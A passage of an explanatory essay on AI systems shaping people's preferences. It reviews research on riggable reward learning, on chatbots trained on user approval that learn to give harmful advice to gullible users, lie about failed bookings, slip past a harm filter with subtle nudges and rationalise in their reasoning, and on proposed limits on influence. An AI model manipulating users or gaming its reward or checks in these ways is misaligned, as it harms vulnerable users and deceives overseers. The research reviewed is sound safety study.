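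Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would think the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Any rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. The same difficulty arises with the forced injection that leaves someone glad to be addicted and the forced cure that leaves someone glad to be sober.

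The numbers arguably leave out something important, since Diana may want to be someone who exercises, while Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies partly on such omissions, and that their model cannot directly represent a preference about changing from one set of preferences to another. Adding these second-order desires might well distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It would help less with a drug that also changed the second-order desires, and someone would still have to decide which facts about a person to include.

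### Can the AI influence what it learns?

Another approach restricts how the AI learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. It compares this AI to a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function assigns 10 to becoming a banker, while the doctor's assigns only 1 to becoming a doctor.

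| What the child believes | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on what | Uninfluenceable | None, because both would give the same answer |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | Decides the answer |

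Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the AI's actions only provide evidence about those facts. Writing $\mu$ for a possible world and $h$ for everything the AI has done and observed, the condition is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Unriggable learning is a weaker condition. It requires only that the AI's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average.

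An AI whose learning is riggable can behave strangely. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. In a simulation where each step reduced the reward by 0.1, an AI that could predict that both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking either. It left the question formally undecided and collected the banker's money. It estimated the value of this at 4.9, but the value under the doctor's reward function was −0.1.

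Making learning unriggable does not prevent all manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss. Normally it gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to get the reward if its opponent wins instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the learning is unriggable. The AI will make the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

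Requiring uninfluenceable learning would not have prevented the failure in the heroin model, because the AI's learning was already uninfluenceable. The AI treated the human's compound utility as a fact that its actions could reveal but not change, and the injection did not alter its belief about that fact.

An AI could instead adopt whatever attitude to heroin the human has after it acts. If it injects them with heroin, their attitude is 2 and supplying heroin scores 2. If it leaves them alone, their attitude is −1 and not supplying heroin scores 1. This AI's learning is riggable, but it faces the same scores and makes the same choice as the AI in the heroin model. An engineer could turn it into that AI by rewriting its two possible goals as one compound utility, without changing its behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues note more generally that the overall reward function an agent maximises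 doesn't show whether its learning process was riggable. If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the AI is learning about something it cannot alter, but an engineer still has to make sure it is the right thing to learn about.

They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Someone could tell the AI to maximise the reward that a person would have written down in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what the person would have written. A similar rule would work for the first injection. Left alone, the human has an attitude of −1, so forcing heroin scores −1 and leaving them alone scores 1. But the rule works because somebody decided to count the preferences a person would have had without the AI. If a dealer had already addicted the person, those preferences would include the craving.

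The protection also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Engineers would therefore have to get a great deal right before switching the AI on, and would have trouble correcting it later.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

The examples so far are small enough to solve on paper. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. The researchers started with the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the highest-rated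 sixteenth, which they counted as a thumbs up, and fewer like the lowest-rated sixteenth, which they counted as a thumbs down. They then repeated the process with new conversations.

In one of four settings, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users with problems such as drug use, drinking, smoking or gambling. Some of these users approved when it encouraged the behaviour they were struggling with. Williams and colleagues call them gameable, meaning that a chatbot can get their approval by harmful means. One was a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, who was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot praised her plan and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

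Before training, the chatbot's replies in this setting were almost entirely harmless. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In follow-up tests, the researchers' measure of harm reached 100% for the most harmful topics. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

The chatbot also learned which users to encourage. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it gave harmful replies to them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. To see why, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. The chatbot then gets the highest ratings by encouraging only the gameable users.

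| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Cautions everyone | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

Targeting gives the highest average, but only by 0.1. A company watching its overall ratings would see a slight improvement and have little reason to suspect a problem.

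In the main experiment, the chatbot could read a description of each user, which might mention that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues worried that this made targeting too easy, so they tried other signals. When the only sign that a user was gameable was a preference for red over blue, the chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster. In another test, all users began with identical messages, and the chatbot had to work out during the conversation who was gameable. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the gameable users and, because it was uncertain who was gameable, also to 20% of the others, who would not have approved of them.

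In one attempt to prevent the harm, the researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

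The researchers then had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot was booking tickets for users and the booking system failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. Filtering stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was bad at spotting such nudges, even though the researchers had told it that hiding an error was deceptive.

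The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning sign either. When the researchers asked it to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning might have led to the advice, or the chatbot might have learned in training to rationalise behaviour it already favoured.

### How simulated approval differs from addiction

Heroin can give someone a desire they did not have before. In the therapy experiment, the simulated user already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to supply it in a single reply. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from deeper and more lasting changes to what people want. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a chatbot to exploit an existing weakness, but much weaker evidence that it would teach a chatbot to create a new one.

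Another of their settings is closer to a first dose of a drug. The user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they might then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. But the researchers built in the good experience, which they admit was unrealistic, and the users had no tolerance, withdrawal or later regret. The conversation also ended after two exchanges. When the researchers trained over up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so the experiments do not test the prediction that longer horizons favour influence.

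Real users might be harder or easier to fool than simulated ones. Williams and colleagues did no experiments with real people, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters about whether the models' answers were correct. That makes it more plausible that the results extend beyond simulations, but being misled about a factual answer is very different from becoming addicted.

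*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, before the 2018 American elections, people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The second result resembles the finding that cigarette taxes made likely smokers happier, since in both cases people may have been using something that made their lives slightly worse. However, neither experiment shows that Facebook changed what its users valued, and people can post gloomier messages without acquiring new desires.

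### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so engineers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose an AI that tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within certain limits on how the person changes.

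One limit concerns inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Let $D_t$ measure how much these layers disagree about what to do at time $t$. The AI may follow a policy only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight and $\varepsilon$ is the total amount of conflict allowed. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they have at the end.

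These limits would allow semaglutide for a drinker who wants to cut down, because the drug weakens a want that conflicts with the drinker's goals. They also count against giving heroin to someone who goes on hating their addiction. But a drug that changed every layer at once could pass both tests, because it would create no lasting conflict and people who were glad of their addiction would endorse it when looking back. A friend who persuaded a contented heroin user to think about quitting might fail the first test by causing months of inner conflict.

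Kanwal and Tran also want to protect people from manipulation and false beliefs. A limit on manipulation could rule out the forced injection even if the person was glad of it afterwards, but to be useful it would also have to allow the friend's conversation, and probably Diana's nudge. Engineers would need to define manipulation by how the change came about, since the person could approve equally afterwards in all three cases.
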